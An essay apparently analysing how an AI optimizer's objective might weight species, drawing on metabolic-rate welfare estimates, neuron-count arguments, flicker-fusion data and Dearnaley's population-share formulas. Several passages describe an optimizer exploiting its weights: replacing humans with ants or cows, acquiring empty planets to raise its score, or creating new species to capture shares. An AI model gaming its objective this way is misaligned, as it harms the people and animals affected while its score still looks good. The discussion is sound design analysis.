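Vasco Grilo, who writes about comparing welfare across species, used metabolic rates to estimate the total welfare of 17 populations, from cattle to soil bacteria, in *Metabolic rate and welfare of animal populations* (January 2026). He wanted to know which creatures might matter most when people decide where to give money, not to restrain an optimizer. He offers a hypothesis about u, the welfare of each creature, while Dearnaley offers a rule for setting w.

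Each of Grilo's estimates is the product of three numbers. One is the size of the population. Another describes living conditions, with 1 for a fully healthy life, 0 for a neutral one and negative numbers for lives worse than that. The last is the welfare of a fully healthy member compared with that of a fully healthy human, which he assumes to be

(B / B of a human)^a,

where B is metabolic rate at rest. With a at 0, a healthy bacterium has as much welfare as a healthy human. With a at 1, ten times the metabolic rate means ten times the welfare. Grilo considers values from 0 to 2 and guesses that 0.5 to 1.5 is the reasonable range. The table shows some of his results, with humanity's total welfare set to 1.

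| Population | Metabolic rate of one member (watts) | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 82.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cattle | 307 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Chickens raised for meat | 5.96 | −1.6 | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| Trees | 8 | 110 | 34 | 11 |
| Soil ants | 0.00004 | −1,230 | −0.86 | −0.0006 |
| Soil nematodes | 1.7 × 10^−9 | −78,000 | −0.35 | −0.000002 |
| Soil bacteria and archaea | 3 × 10^−15 | −64 billion | −389 | −0.000002 |

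The results depend almost entirely on the exponent, a. Across Grilo's range, the total weight of soil microbes goes from 64 billion times that of humanity at one end to almost nothing at the other. The populations differ least when a is 1.07, but the largest total is still about nine million times the smallest.

The values for living conditions are mostly guesses, as Grilo says. He gives trees 0.25, cattle and wild mammals a third, and soil animals and microbes −0.25. Nobody knows whether a nematode experiences anything at all, or whether its life is good or bad if it does. Changing −0.25 to 0.25 would make the largest harm in the table the largest benefit.

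Some of the results are odd even if we accept the guesses. If a = 1, the formula gives a healthy cow 3.7 times the welfare of a healthy human, because the cow uses 307 watts and the human uses 82.8. It also makes trees matter 34 times as much as humanity, although they have no neurons. One commenter suggested that metabolic rate probably tracks welfare only because it tracks the number of neurons, in which case the formula shouldn't apply to trees or bacteria. Grilo replied that this may well be right, but that it was still worth learning more about how species compare.

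The figure for soil microbes also looks too high when compared with another estimate of energy use in soil. Grilo's population and metabolic rate imply that soil bacteria and archaea use about 915 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), but Hoehler and colleagues estimate that everything living in the soil, apart from plants, uses about 50. Grilo's figure is probably higher because it takes the rate for a typical microbe from the formula for all life, while many soil microbes are short of food and barely active. Using 50 terawatts would lower the microbes' total at an exponent of 1 from 389 times humanity's to at most 21 times. Microbes would still outweigh humanity, but a designer who used the formula to set their weights would be off by a factor of 18.

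Dearnaley put an ant's needs at a ten-millionth of a human's, but by Grilo's figures a resting ant uses about a two-millionth as much energy as a resting human. If energy were the binding resource, weights based on Dearnaley's figure would be five times too low for ants, and the optimizer would replace the ants with humans.

These estimates already have practical consequences. Ambitious Impact, an organization that helps start charities, puts the welfare range of a shrimp at about 20 percent of a human's, after allowing for the chance that shrimp aren't sentient. Grilo thinks that a few millionths would be a much better guess and that, if so, funding for shrimp welfare should fall by more than 90 percent.

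If his hypothesis were true, it would also change what an optimizer does under equal weights. If welfare is proportional to B^a and energy is the binding resource, welfare per unit of energy is proportional to B^(a − 1). When a is exactly 1, every species produces the same welfare per unit of energy without any special weights. Adding metabolic weights would then count metabolic rate twice, and a human would contribute two million times as much to the score per watt as an ant. So before using metabolic rate as a weight, a designer must determine how welfare varies with it, or remove that variation by rescaling, as Dearnaley does.

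### Warm-blooded animals

In a comment on Grilo's post about the Hoehler paper, Bob Fischer, who led Rethink Priorities' work on moral weights, doubted that metabolic rate has much to do with an animal's capacity for pleasure and pain. Warm-blooded animals use a lot of energy to stay active when it is cold, while cold-blooded animals use less but depend on the weather. Fischer saw no obvious link between this trade-off and what goes on in an animal's mind.

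*Allometries of Maximum Growth Rate versus Body Mass at Maximum Growth* finds that, after adjusting for temperature, a resting mammal uses more than three times as much energy as a reptile if both weigh 100 kilograms, and about nine times as much if both weigh a gram. In the wild, the gap ranges from four to twenty-five times. On Grilo's hypothesis with an exponent of 1, a healthy mammal the size of a large lizard would have several times the lizard's welfare, largely because it uses more energy to keep warm.

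Grilo answered that producing anything takes energy, so energy use should have some bearing on producing welfare. He added that biologists often find power laws between body size and other traits. He also argued that welfare may be proportional to the number of neurons raised to some power a, and that metabolic rate is roughly proportional to the number of neurons raised to another power b. Welfare would then be proportional to metabolic rate raised to the power a/b. As evidence for the link between welfare and neurons, he pointed out that the number of neurons raised to the power of 0.188 fits the welfare ranges in Fischer's own book quite well.

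This doesn't really answer the objection, because a trend across animals of very different sizes is weak evidence about two animals of the same size with different metabolic rates. The argument also implies a much lower exponent than the ones Grilo uses. By his figures, a shrimp has about a millionth of a human's neurons and five millionths of a human's metabolic rate, which makes metabolic rate proportional to neurons to the power of about 0.9. Dividing 0.188 by 0.9 gives an exponent of about 0.2. One species is weak evidence, but at 0.2 an optimizer with equal weights would get roughly 100,000 times as much welfare per watt from ants as from humans.

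A natural fix is to count only the energy the brain uses. Grilo cites an article suggesting that the brain's share of the body's energy may be roughly constant, so he expects similar results for animals. Trees and bacteria would get no weight because they have no brains.

Fischer's objection matters much less to a designer who only wants to keep the optimizer from favoring any species. The optimizer has to supply the energy an animal uses to keep warm whether or not that energy adds to the animal's welfare, so the weight should include it. Under mass weights, a 100-kilogram crocodile counts as much as a 100-kilogram human but uses perhaps a third of the energy, so an optimizer short of energy would replace people with crocodiles.

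### Metabolism against total footprint

People use most of their energy outside their bodies. Hoehler and colleagues calculate from food intake that human metabolism uses 1.07 terawatts. Human technology uses 18.5 terawatts, about 17 times as much. With eight billion people, that is roughly 130 watts per person for metabolism and 2,300 watts for technology.

In the selection rule, c is all the resources used to keep a being, including those for houses, hospitals and transport if the optimizer provides them. Suppose energy is the binding resource, a human has the average human footprint and a mouse needs only food. If both have the same welfare and the designer weights them by metabolic rate, a human adds about an eighteenth as much to the score per watt as a mouse, so the optimizer keeps the mice. The designer would have to raise the human weight about 18-fold for the two to tie.

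How much energy a person needs is hard to pin down. Per gram of body carbon, the population of the United States uses energy as fast as a sprinting antelope, by Hoehler and colleagues' figures. That works out at around 9,000 watts per person, nearly four times the world average. Need weights are the same for every human, so the designer has to choose between the American figure, the world average and a lower one. For humans to tie with less resource-intensive minds, the figure has to match the energy the optimizer will actually use on each person, which depends on the kind of life it will give them. Weights based on each person's own use would avoid the choice, but they would reward people for using more.

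Livestock show how much the measure matters at the scale of whole populations.

| Measure | Humanity | Livestock | Livestock relative to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass (billions of tonnes of carbon) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Metabolism (terawatts) | 1.07 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Metabolism and technology (terawatts) | 19.6 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

Weighting moral claims by body mass gives the world's farm animals about the same total moral weight as its people. Weighting by metabolic rate gives them nearly four times as much weight as people, and weighting by total footprint gives them a fifth as much.

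The last row adds watts of food to watts of fuel and electricity as if they were interchangeable. As a rule of thumb, Hoehler and colleagues say that plants capture about ten joules of sunlight for every joule of chemical energy they store. If we count food as the sunlight captured to produce it and leave fuel and electricity unchanged, livestock again use more than humanity, at about 39 terawatts to 29. A designer might prefer this measure if farmland were scarce and fuel plentiful.

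Plant growth is another possible measure. *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* cites estimates that humans appropriate between 10 and 55 percent of all plant growth on land, with 40 percent as a best guess. That range would leave the moral weight of humans uncertain by a factor of five. The estimates also include the grass that domestic animals graze, so if a cow's moral weight reflects the grass it eats, the same grass counts twice. The designer then has to decide whether to count it toward the cow's weight or toward that of the person who will eat the cow.

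## Looking for a moral reason behind the weights

So far, the only argument for need weights is that they might stop an optimizer from replacing one species with another. The weights would be easier to defend if animals that are large or use a lot of energy also mattered more for some independent reason. But that reason would have to make a human matter about ten million times as much as an ant.

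A moral reason for the weights could affect either u or w. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik discusses a distinction drawn by the philosopher David DeGrazia. Suppose someone hits a human and a raccoon. The human may suffer more, and so have more at stake. Or the two may suffer equally, and we may still think it worse to hit the human. More suffering means a larger u, while more concern for the same suffering means a larger w. The optimizer responds only to w × u, so increasing either one would help the designer.

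### Arguments about brain size

Large animals usually have large brains, so brain size is an obvious place to look for a moral reason behind the weights. Tomasik sets out arguments for and against giving bigger brains more weight, and remains undecided. He thinks how much a brain suffers is partly a judgment about which of its features we care about, so he doesn't think neuroscientists could discover a correct answer.

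The podcaster Robert Wiblin proposed one of the simplest arguments that a mind's size matters morally. He compared a mouse with a Mouse+, which has the same brain with a lot of extra machinery attached. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can and much more, and it would be strange if the extra machinery counted for nothing. I find this convincing, but it doesn't establish how much the extra machinery counts, since someone who thinks a Mouse+ is worth 1.001 mice can accept the whole argument.

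Another case involves splitting a brain. A mad scientist removes half of your brain, puts it in a body whose own brain is dead, and rewires both halves until two people can get on with their lives. If half a brain is enough for a person, perhaps the whole brain already held two people's worth of experience. But Tomasik also uses the case to argue for counting individuals equally. The two people would have two votes, and most of us would probably say that they deserve more concern than the one person did, although nobody has added a single neuron. Anyone who weights strictly by size has to say that the total stayed the same. (The thickness of a computer's wires raises a similar puzzle.)

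Bigger brains also do more things at once. Humans have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents, and the regions that generate pleasure are about a thousand times larger, around a cubic centimeter rather than a cubic millimeter. Unlike Mouse+, this argument implies how much weight to give each brain, roughly in proportion to its number of neurons. It works best if a big brain resembles many small brains side by side, which Tomasik doubts. A rat's brain might contain a thousand parts that each resemble an insect's brain. When the rat hurts itself, many of those parts keep passing along information as before, whereas an injury may occupy an insect's whole brain.

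His main argument against weighting by brain size compares Harry the Human with Sam the Snail. Harry is doing jumping jacks to music when his knee starts to hurt. At first 500 neurons signal pain and 500 signal enjoyment, and he wonders whether to stop. The pain signals then drop to 50, and he carries on. Sam is crawling toward something he finds sexually attractive, with 5 signals of enjoyment, when an experimenter gives him a shock that produces 50 pain signals, and he recoils at once. Both now have 50 pain signals, but Harry barely notices his, while Sam's may be among the worst experiences he can remember. If welfare depends on how a signal compares with everything else in the same mind, a small brain can suffer as badly as a large one.

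Carl Shulman, the coauthor of the paper on digital minds, replied that Harry could still make most of his choices if all his pleasures and pains were ten times weaker. But he would remember the earlier ones as stronger and more important, which suggests that absolute strength matters. Tomasik answered that Sam would say the same if his signals became ten times weaker. Each can compare his present experience with his own past experience, but not with the other's.

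Tomasik also thinks Sam's case can be pushed too far. Many processors contain a branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which instructions the program will need next. If we treat it as a tiny agent, it can only be right or wrong, so every wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. Rescaling everyone's welfare would judge each mind only against its own range, which would make a wrong guess comparable to a zebra being torn apart while conscious, a comparison hardly anyone would accept.

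Weighting by brain size would also give men slightly more weight than women on average, because their brains are slightly larger on average, and nobody should conclude that men matter more. Defenders of the approach can say that treating all people as equals prevents much harm, whether or not brain size matters morally. Need weights avoid the problem by giving every member of a species the same weight. But if brain size is the moral reason for the weights, it's hard to see why a designer should use the species average instead of each individual's brain size.

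Small brains can also produce a surprising range of behavior. In one set of counts that Tomasik quotes, honeybee workers have 59 distinct behaviors, compared with 22 for moose, 44 for De Brazza's monkeys and 123 for bottlenose dolphins. The biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven explain that big animals need bigger neurons for physical reasons, and that bigger brains contain more copies of the same circuits. The copies make perception more precise and increase storage, but they rarely produce new kinds of behavior. Tomasik compares a small brain to a startup, where each employee matters a lot, and a large brain to a corporation, where whole departments do the same job.

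Tomasik therefore suggests weighting by the number of neurons raised to a power between 0 and 1. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but his intuition is that the human matters at most 100 times as much, which gives an exponent of 2/5.

### One injury or a whole life

Tomasik thinks moral weight should rise closer to proportionally with brain size when we compare whole lives than when we compare single injuries. To show why, he pictures a human brain as a million "insects", or parts with 100,000 neurons each. At any moment, some of these parts are getting what they want and others aren't. Suppose a tenth of the parts, or 100,000, are suffering on an ordinary day.

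If someone punches this person in the face, the number of suffering "insects" rises from 100,000 to 200,000. The punch adds 100,000 rather than a million because most of the brain is busy with other things. An injury then matters 100,000 times as much in a brain with a million parts as in a brain with one part, and 100,000 is a million raised to the power of 5/6.

Ten ordinary minutes give a different result. A real insect that suffers a tenth of the time suffers for one minute. The human brain, with 100,000 parts suffering at any moment, has a million "insect"-minutes of suffering, so the human counts a million times as much. Tomasik warns that he made up the inputs and that others would give different answers. He also cares more about a real insect than about a part of a human brain with the same number of neurons, because the insect is more independent and can do more on its own.

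An optimizer choosing which beings to keep is comparing whole lives, so on this argument it should use weights that are close to linear. These are also the most favorable to humans of the weights considered so far.

### Insects, chickens and cattle

The philosopher William MacAskill was once asked whether he would rather save one horse-sized duck or a hundred duck-sized horses, and he chose the horses. His best guess at the time was that an animal's importance depends on the logarithm of its neural mass, so the giant duck would matter only slightly more than each tiny horse. He soon realized that this rule fitted his intuitions about insects badly.

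In 2015, Shulman worked out what such rules imply for farming. He compared weights proportional to the number of neurons, its square root and its logarithm. The last three columns show how many insects one animal is worth under each rule.

| Animal | Neurons | Linear | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 200 million | 2,000 | 45 | 1.66 |
| Cow | 3 billion | 30,000 | 173 | 1.90 |

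(Shulman's own table gives 4.48 for the last figure, but 9.48 divided by 5 is 1.90.)

People who favored square roots or logarithms usually wanted a cow or a pig to count for up to ten times as much as a chicken. They also tended to think farming matters mainly because of the farmed animals, not the wild insects on farmland. Shulman pointed out that these views conflict. There are probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for every farmed land animal, and most farmed land animals are chickens. With 200,000 insects per chicken, the insects together count for 100 times as much as the chicken under linear weights, about 4,500 times as much under square roots and 120,000 times as much under logarithms.

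Doubts about whether insects feel anything don't change this result much. In a survey of 13 experts, seven put the probability that insects can suffer between 20 and 50 percent. Even at 20 percent, the insects would outweigh the chicken by 20 to 1 under linear weights.

### Whether neurons are the right thing to count

If moral weight scaled linearly with neuron count, a human with 86 billion neurons would count for 390 times as much as a chicken with 220 million. Neuron counts are popular partly because researchers can measure them, but Adam Shriver, writing for Rethink Priorities, argues that they only seem convenient. People usually care about how much information a brain processes, which also depends on how many connections each neuron has, how far apart the neurons are, how fast signals travel and how soon a neuron can fire again. Some of these factors favor small brains, and nobody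 can yet measure all of them across whole brains.

One reason for counting neurons anyway is that animals with more of them tend to be more intelligent. But we don't usually think that intelligence makes someone's pain matter more, or we would care less about the pain of small children. Intelligence may even make pain easier to bear. A person at the dentist knows the pain will end soon, and an animal that can't understand this may suffer more.

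Perhaps extra neurons instead produce more consciousness or stronger feelings, but the evidence for this is poor. In one study, people who were more sensitive to pain had a thicker cortex in one brain region, but other studies link more pain to less brain volume in areas associated with pain. Neuroscientists have run hundreds of brain-imaging experiments looking for a reliable sign of pain, but they still haven't found one that works in all the relevant conditions. Patterns of activity seem to matter more than the number of active neurons.

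Shriver grants that some abilities relevant to welfare need a minimum number of neurons. To feel pain in a leg, for example, an animal presumably has to represent its body, register how intense the pain is and connect it to what it does next. But bees can use one sense to recognize an object they know through another, and they appear to play, so the minimum may be low. If an ability matters, researchers can test for it directly instead of guessing from brain size. Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be one input among several.

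This is a good argument against relying on neurons alone, but it doesn't help the designer of need weights. If extra neurons add less to welfare than the linear rule assumes, humans lose some of the advantage the rule gives them over ants.

### Comparing neurons with needs

Even under the linear rule, an optimizer would still replace humans with ants. An ant has about 250,000 neurons. Shriver puts the human figure at 86 billion, and Tomasik uses a rounder 100 billion, so the rule counts a human as roughly 350,000 to 400,000 ants. But a human uses as many resources as ten million ants. From the same resources, ants therefore produce about 25 to 30 times as much weighted welfare as humans, though this is a much smaller advantage than they have under equal weights.

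Rules that give less weight to neuron count favor ants far more. With Tomasik's exponent of 2/5, a human is worth about 160 ants, and ants still provide about 60,000 times as much weighted value per unit of resources. Grilo found that an exponent of 0.188 fits the welfare ranges in Bob Fischer's book. With that exponent, a human is worth about 11 ants, and the ants' advantage rises to about 900,000 to one. Extending that fit to ants is speculative, since Rethink Priorities describes its published welfare ranges as placeholders and is especially cautious about invertebrates. But the extrapolation would have to undervalue humans relative to ants by a factor of nearly a million for the optimizer to favor humans.

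An exponent of about 1.26 would make ants and humans tie, but it wouldn't make other animals tie with humans. The next table shows each kind of animal's weighted welfare per watt, relative to a human's, if energy is the binding resource and the animals differ only in moral weight and energy use. It uses Grilo's resting metabolic rates, which put a human's energy needs at about two million times an ant's instead of ten million.

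| Animal | Weight proportional to neurons | Neurons to the power of 0.4 | Neurons to the power of 0.188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cow | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Chicken | 0.04 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Ant | 6 | 13,000 | 190,000 |

Ants rank first in every column, and cows rank last. A cow uses 3.7 times as much energy as a human and has about one twenty-ninth as many neurons. For the two to tie, the cow's claim would need 3.7 times the weight of the human's, so no rule that gives more weight to more neurons can produce a tie. A steeper rule would help humans against ants, but it would put cows even further behind humans.

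One suggestion in Tomasik's essay is that moral weight might grow with the square of the number of neurons, as the number of possible connections in a brain does. A human would then be worth about 120 billion ants, and an optimizer would favor humans by 12,000 to one per unit of resources. But a human neuron has only about 7,000 connections on average, not the billions this would require, and a brain in which everything was connected equally to everything else couldn't store much information.

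Averaging over these rules doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a designer thinks that linear weights and equal weights are equally likely to be right, and that a human is worth 350,000 ants under the linear rule. If we fix an ant's value at 1, a human is worth about 175,000 ants on average. If we instead fix a human's value at 1, an ant is worth about half a human on average, so a human is worth about two ants. Both answers are far below ten million, and which one we get depends on which species' value we hold fixed, a difficulty that philosophers call the two envelopes problem.

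### Why small animals have large brains for their bodies

Neuron weights fall short because brains shrink much more slowly than bodies do. A mouse's brain is about the same share of its body weight as a human's, and an insect's can be around a sixth. A kilogram of ants (about 300,000) has roughly as many neurons as a 70-kilogram person.

Even a tiny animal needs a certain number of neurons to find food, avoid danger and coordinate its legs. Insects also have very small nerve cells and pack them tightly. Larger animals do need more neurons, since they have more skin to sense with and more muscle to control. But as the full Rethink Priorities report on neuron counts points out, they tend to need these extra neurons whether or not they are more intelligent. So the number of neurons rises with body size, but more slowly than the need for resources, and some of the increase probably has little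 to do with welfare.

I think the main obstacle to finding a moral reason for need weights is that most of the resources a large animal uses go to muscle, bone, gut and other tissue that hardly anyone thinks matters in itself. The things that might matter in themselves, such as feeling, learning or having preferences, depend on the brain, and small animals have a lot of brain for the resources they use. Basing moral weight on the mind will therefore tend to favor small animals per unit of resource, unless minds like theirs count for almost nothing.

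### Small animals may experience more time

A fast metabolism might still matter if it changed what an animal's life is like. It might make time seem to pass more slowly, so that the animal experiences more in each hour. But this would favor small animals, because the evidence on time concerns energy use per gram, which is greatest in them. Need weights instead depend on total energy use, so they favor large animals.

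Researchers can measure how fast a bird sees, though not how long an hour feels to it. A lamp that flashes quickly enough appears to shine steadily. The lowest rate at which this happens is the critical flicker fusion frequency, which is about 60 flashes a second (60 hertz) for humans. To find it in animals, researchers either train them to respond to flickering light or record the electrical activity of the retina.

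Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, compared the fastest flicker that 34 vertebrate species can see. After adjusting for the light each species usually lives in, they found that this limit rose by about 13 hertz with a tenfold increase in metabolic rate per gram and fell by about 2 hertz with every extra 10 kilograms of body mass. They suggest that fast vision takes energy and is wasted on an animal too heavy to change direction quickly.

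Later work complicates this picture. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (Boström et al., 2016) used a model based on Healy's data to predict a frequency of 95 hertz for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, but the measured frequency is 146 hertz. *A flashing light may not be that flashy* (Lafitte, Sordello et al., 2022) reviewed measurements for 156 species and found no significant effect of body size in a model that also took light exposure into account. That model left out insects, the group with the fastest vision in the review, because data on their body mass were lacking. Insects averaged 151 hertz, compared with 42 for mammals.

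An animal's way of life seems to affect how fast it sees more than its size does. In a study of 237 species described in Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals “see the world" more quickly than others* (2026), flying animals had frequencies about twice as high as those of other animals, and predators that chase their prey also saw faster. In water, smaller species tended to see faster than larger ones. But small animals vary widely. One land snail in Lafitte's review reached only about 0.6 hertz, while *Physiological properties of the visual system in the Green Weaver ant* reports 132 hertz for weaver ants and 142 to 189 for day-active bull ants.

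Fast vision may not mean that time feels slower. Our fusion frequency drops when we walk into a dark room, but time doesn't seem to pass faster. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* estimates about a 40 percent chance that the two roughly correspond under ideal conditions. The link is most plausible for animals that rely on sight and have decisions to make, such as ground squirrels, which choose alarm calls based on the predator and where it is. A tsetse fly also has very fast vision, but it may need it only to trigger its reflexes sooner.

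In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that felt time matters in itself. People in car crashes often report that a few seconds seemed like minutes. On one explanation, their thoughts speed up, so events outside seem slow by comparison. Mogensen sees no reason why faster thoughts alone should make any pain they feel during those seconds worse. Faster thoughts might change how intense the pain feels, but that is separate from how long it lasts. He reaches the same conclusion about explanations based on how quickly an animal perceives things.

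If felt time did matter, and flicker fusion measured it exactly, a weaver ant would experience 2.2 hours for each hour a human does. Under linear neuron weights, ants would then outweigh humans by about 55 or 65 to one instead of 25 or 30 to one. To restore the tie that need weights were supposed to create, the designer would have to cut each ant's weight by more than half because ants experience more.

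## Fixing how many of each kind there should be

Need weights are supposed to keep an optimizer from favoring one species over another, but they don't affect how many members each species should have. Every human gets the same weight however many humans there are, so the weight multiplies the whole species' score by a constant. In the one-species model with a budget of 1,000 c0, the best outcome under equal weights was 368 beings with welfare 1. If we give each of them a weight of ten million, their score rises from 368 to 3.68 billion. The score of every other population rises by the same factor, so the optimizer still chooses 368 beings.

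Dearnaley considers this kind of outcome too crowded, although each of the 368 beings gets 2.72 times what a neutral life requires. A designer who wants them to live better needs a weight that changes with population size.

### One share per species

Dearnaley arrives at such a weight while looking for a defense of need weights that people might accept. The best he finds is fairness between species, in which each species would get the same total moral weight and divide it among its members. Since the Earth can support far more ants than humans, each ant would get a much smaller share than each human. He offers this only as a debating position. The shares would match need weights only if every species used the same total amount of resources.

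With these share weights, a species with a total of 1 and a population of P gives each member a weight of 1/P. Its contribution to the score is then

P × (1/P) × u = u,

the average welfare of its members, which is what average utilitarianism would maximize if there were only one species. A hundred humans contribute as much as ten billion equally happy ones. The optimizer gains nothing by adding members, and it gains by removing them as long as the survivors can do something useful with the extra resources. In the model it keeps a single being, gives it the whole budget and gets a score of 6.91.

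Dearnaley expects a real population to shrink until the risk of accidental extinction outweighs any further gain in comfort. Wild populations recover because animals with more food have more surviving young. But in the world he imagines, an AI controls every species' births, so numbers recover only if the AI's objective favors recovery.

### Two compromises

To avoid both extremes, Dearnaley suggests two weights that fall as the population grows, but more slowly than 1/P. One is P^(−k), where k is a small fraction, and the other is 1 + k/P, where k is a large number. In both, the designer picks the constant k, which is unrelated to the exponent that relates metabolic rate to body mass.

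With the first formula, the score in the one-species model is

P^(1 − k) × ln(1,000/P).

Setting the derivative to zero gives a welfare of 1/(1 − k) for each being. A designer who wants everyone to have welfare 2 can therefore set k to 0.5 for any budget that isn't tiny.

With the second formula, the score is

(P + k) × u = P × u + k × u,

or total welfare plus k times average welfare.

| Weight of each being | Best population | Welfare of each |
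|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 1.00 |
| P^(−0.2) | 287 | 1.25 |
| P^(−0.5) | 135 | 2.00 |
| P^(−0.8) | 7 | 5.0 |
| 1/P | 1 | 6.91 |
| 1 + 50/P | 314 | 1.16 |
| 1 + 62/P | 299 | 1.21 |
| 1 + 63/P | 1 | 6.91 |
| 1 + 100/P | 1 | 6.91 |

As k rises, the first formula gradually reduces the population, reaching a single being at a k of about 0.85. The second formula works well up to a k of 62, after which the population drops from 299 beings to one.

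The case of k = 100 shows why. The best large population has about 244 beings with welfare 1.41 each, for a total of 344. Adding a hundred times their average, 141, gives a score of 485. A single being with the whole budget has a total welfare of only 7, but a hundred times its average is 691, which gives a score of 698. As the population shrinks from 244, the score falls to a low of 449 at about fifty beings, then rises again. The large population and the single being are therefore separate peaks, and the optimizer switches from one to the other as soon as the single being scores higher.

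The switch depends on the assumption that welfare grows with the logarithm of resources without limit. A being with a thousand times what it needs for a neutral life probably can't use most of it. Suppose instead that welfare follows the same curve but stops rising at 2, which a being reaches with about 7.4 c0. Under 1 + k/P, the best population then falls smoothly from 368 to 135 as k rises from 0 to 135, and stays at 135 for larger k. With 135 beings, everyone is already at the ceiling, so removing one would reduce total welfare without making anyone else better off. If the ceiling is 3, a smaller jump remains, from about 194 beings to 50 when k rises from 124 to 125.

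Even with a ceiling, pure share weights don't determine how many beings there should be. With a ceiling of 2, every population from 1 to 135 gets the same score, so the optimizer is indifferent between one being and 135. Dearnaley also notices this indifference.

He says that k should fit each species' curve relating happiness to resources. That would be hard to do for ten million species. Under 1 + k/P, the designer would also have to know how happy one animal would be with the resources of its entire species, which nobody has observed.

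### Keeping the mix of species steady

Dearnaley also hopes that weights that rise as a species' population shrinks will make up for small errors in estimating its needs. He accepts that the population may settle at a somewhat different level from the one the designer planned.

This works for P^(−k). In the earlier example, large beings need 100 units each and small ones need 1, with the same fixed welfare. Suppose the budget is raised to 100,000 units and the designer wants 500 large beings and 50,000 small ones. With k at 0.2 and the right weights, the optimizer keeps exactly those numbers. If the weight of the large beings is 1 percent too low, it keeps about 487 large beings and 51,300 small ones. Under plain need weights, the same error would have left no large beings.

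If a species' weight is wrong by some factor, its population relative to other species changes by that factor raised to the power 1/k. In the earlier example with ten million species, the most overstated weight was about 5 percent too high. With k at 0.2, that species ends up about 28 percent above its target relative to an accurately weighted one, instead of taking the whole budget. Larger errors are still dangerous. If the weight of the large beings were half what it should be, only about 30 of the 500 would remain. Raising k to 0.5 would leave about 200, but a higher k also makes the optimizer keep fewer beings overall and make each of them richer.

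The designer must also choose the target numbers, because need weights multiplied by P^(−k) don't produce them. If the weights are 100 × P^(−k) for a large being and P^(−k) for a small one, the best outcome has about 990 of each. A designer who applied this to humans and ants would get one ant per human. To reach any other mix and hold it steady, the weight has to depend on how far each species is above or below the target the designer chose for it.

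Dearnaley makes the same claim for 1 + k/P, but he seems to be wrong. When welfare per being is fixed, a species contributes (P + k) × u to the score, multiplied by its need weight. As its population falls, each member's weight rises, but each further death still lowers the score by the same amount. The optimizer therefore keeps cutting the population until one member is left, and it stops there because losing the last one would also lose the k × u. So the formula guards against complete extinction but doesn't keep a population near its target.

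### When resources grow

Fixed shares give an optimizer little reason to seek new resources. In the one-species model, doubling the budget under a weight of 1/P raises the score only from 6.91 to 7.60. Dearnaley thinks settling another planet and filling it with happy animals should count as a clear improvement. He therefore proposes scaling up the shares, so that two Earths would hold twice the population and produce twice the score.

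Doubling each species' share isn't enough, because it only multiplies the score by a constant and the optimizer still keeps one being, now with two planets to itself. Under P^(−k), the population doubles without any adjustment, because the best welfare per being doesn't depend on the budget. The score doesn't quite double, so the designer also has to multiply the weights by 2^k.

Dearnaley's fix for 1 + k/P is to double k. This would work if welfare had a low enough ceiling. Without one, doubling k can cause the collapse he wants to avoid. With a budget of 1,000 c0 and k at 60, the best population is about 301. With a budget of 2,000 c0 and k at 120, the best population should be 602, but 602 beings score 867 and a single being scores 920.

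At larger scales the formula hardly works. Suppose the budget is large enough that equal weights would give eight billion beings. By raising k, a designer could bring the best population down to about 7.6 billion. Raising k any further would reduce it to one, because a single being with that whole budget would have welfare of about 24.

Weights that grow with resources also create a new incentive to acquire resources. If everyone's weight goes up when the optimizer acquires a second planet, its score rises even if it leaves the planet empty and nobody's life improves. To prevent this, a designer would have to count only resources that some being uses, and then decide what counts as use.

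### Deciding what counts as a species

Share weights make moral weight depend on how biologists classify animals. Biologists long treated African elephants as one species, and many now recognize two. With one share per species, that change doubles the elephants' combined weight, even though the elephants themselves are the same. Under P^(−k), splitting a species into equal halves multiplies its combined weight by 2^k, an increase of 15 percent if k is 0.2 and 41 percent if k is 0.5.

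Larger groups would help with elephants but would greatly change other results. Biologists have named well over ten thousand species of ants. If each species gets an equal share, ants together have more than ten thousand times humanity's weight, but if all ants form one group, they have the same weight as humanity.

An optimizer with genetic engineering could create new species to gain their shares. In the extreme case, every being is its own species, so P is 1 for each species and every being gets a full share. The score is then total welfare again, and the one-species model returns to 368 beings. Dearnaley says he hasn't started to think about how to handle new or extinct species. One possible rule, much like one he has proposed for people, would fix the list of species on a certain date and have all later branches divide their ancestor's share.

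### One share for all the copies

In *3. Uploading*, an earlier part of the same sequence, Dearnaley considers uploads, which are computer emulations of particular people. He thinks an upload should have human rights because it would have human desires and would resent being a second-class citizen. But an upload could also copy itself, so he proposes allotting one vote and one unit of moral weight to each original biological person. If that person's upload makes a thousand copies, they all share that allotment, along with the original person if he or she is still alive.

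A thought experiment from an online forum shows what fixing the numbers is meant to prevent. An AI is about to work out what humanity wants, counting everyone equally. A villain uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, giving each a unique experience so that the AI can't treat them as one person. Everyone else together now has less than 1 percent of the say. One proposed defense gives minds less weight the more they resemble other minds, but the villain could vary traits he doesn't care about, such as each copy's favorite color. Counting biological originals gives him one share however he varies the copies.

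The idea came up again in January 2026, in the comments on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*. A commenter objected to Dearnaley's warning that giving very capable AIs moral weight could lead to human extinction. The commenter argued that most people would see that it is unfair to give equal votes to beings that can copy themselves at will, whether AIs or uploads. The commenter suggested instead giving each distinct AI model that humans create one share, to divide among all its running copies and successors. The commenter thought even this might be much too generous, but far better than extinction.

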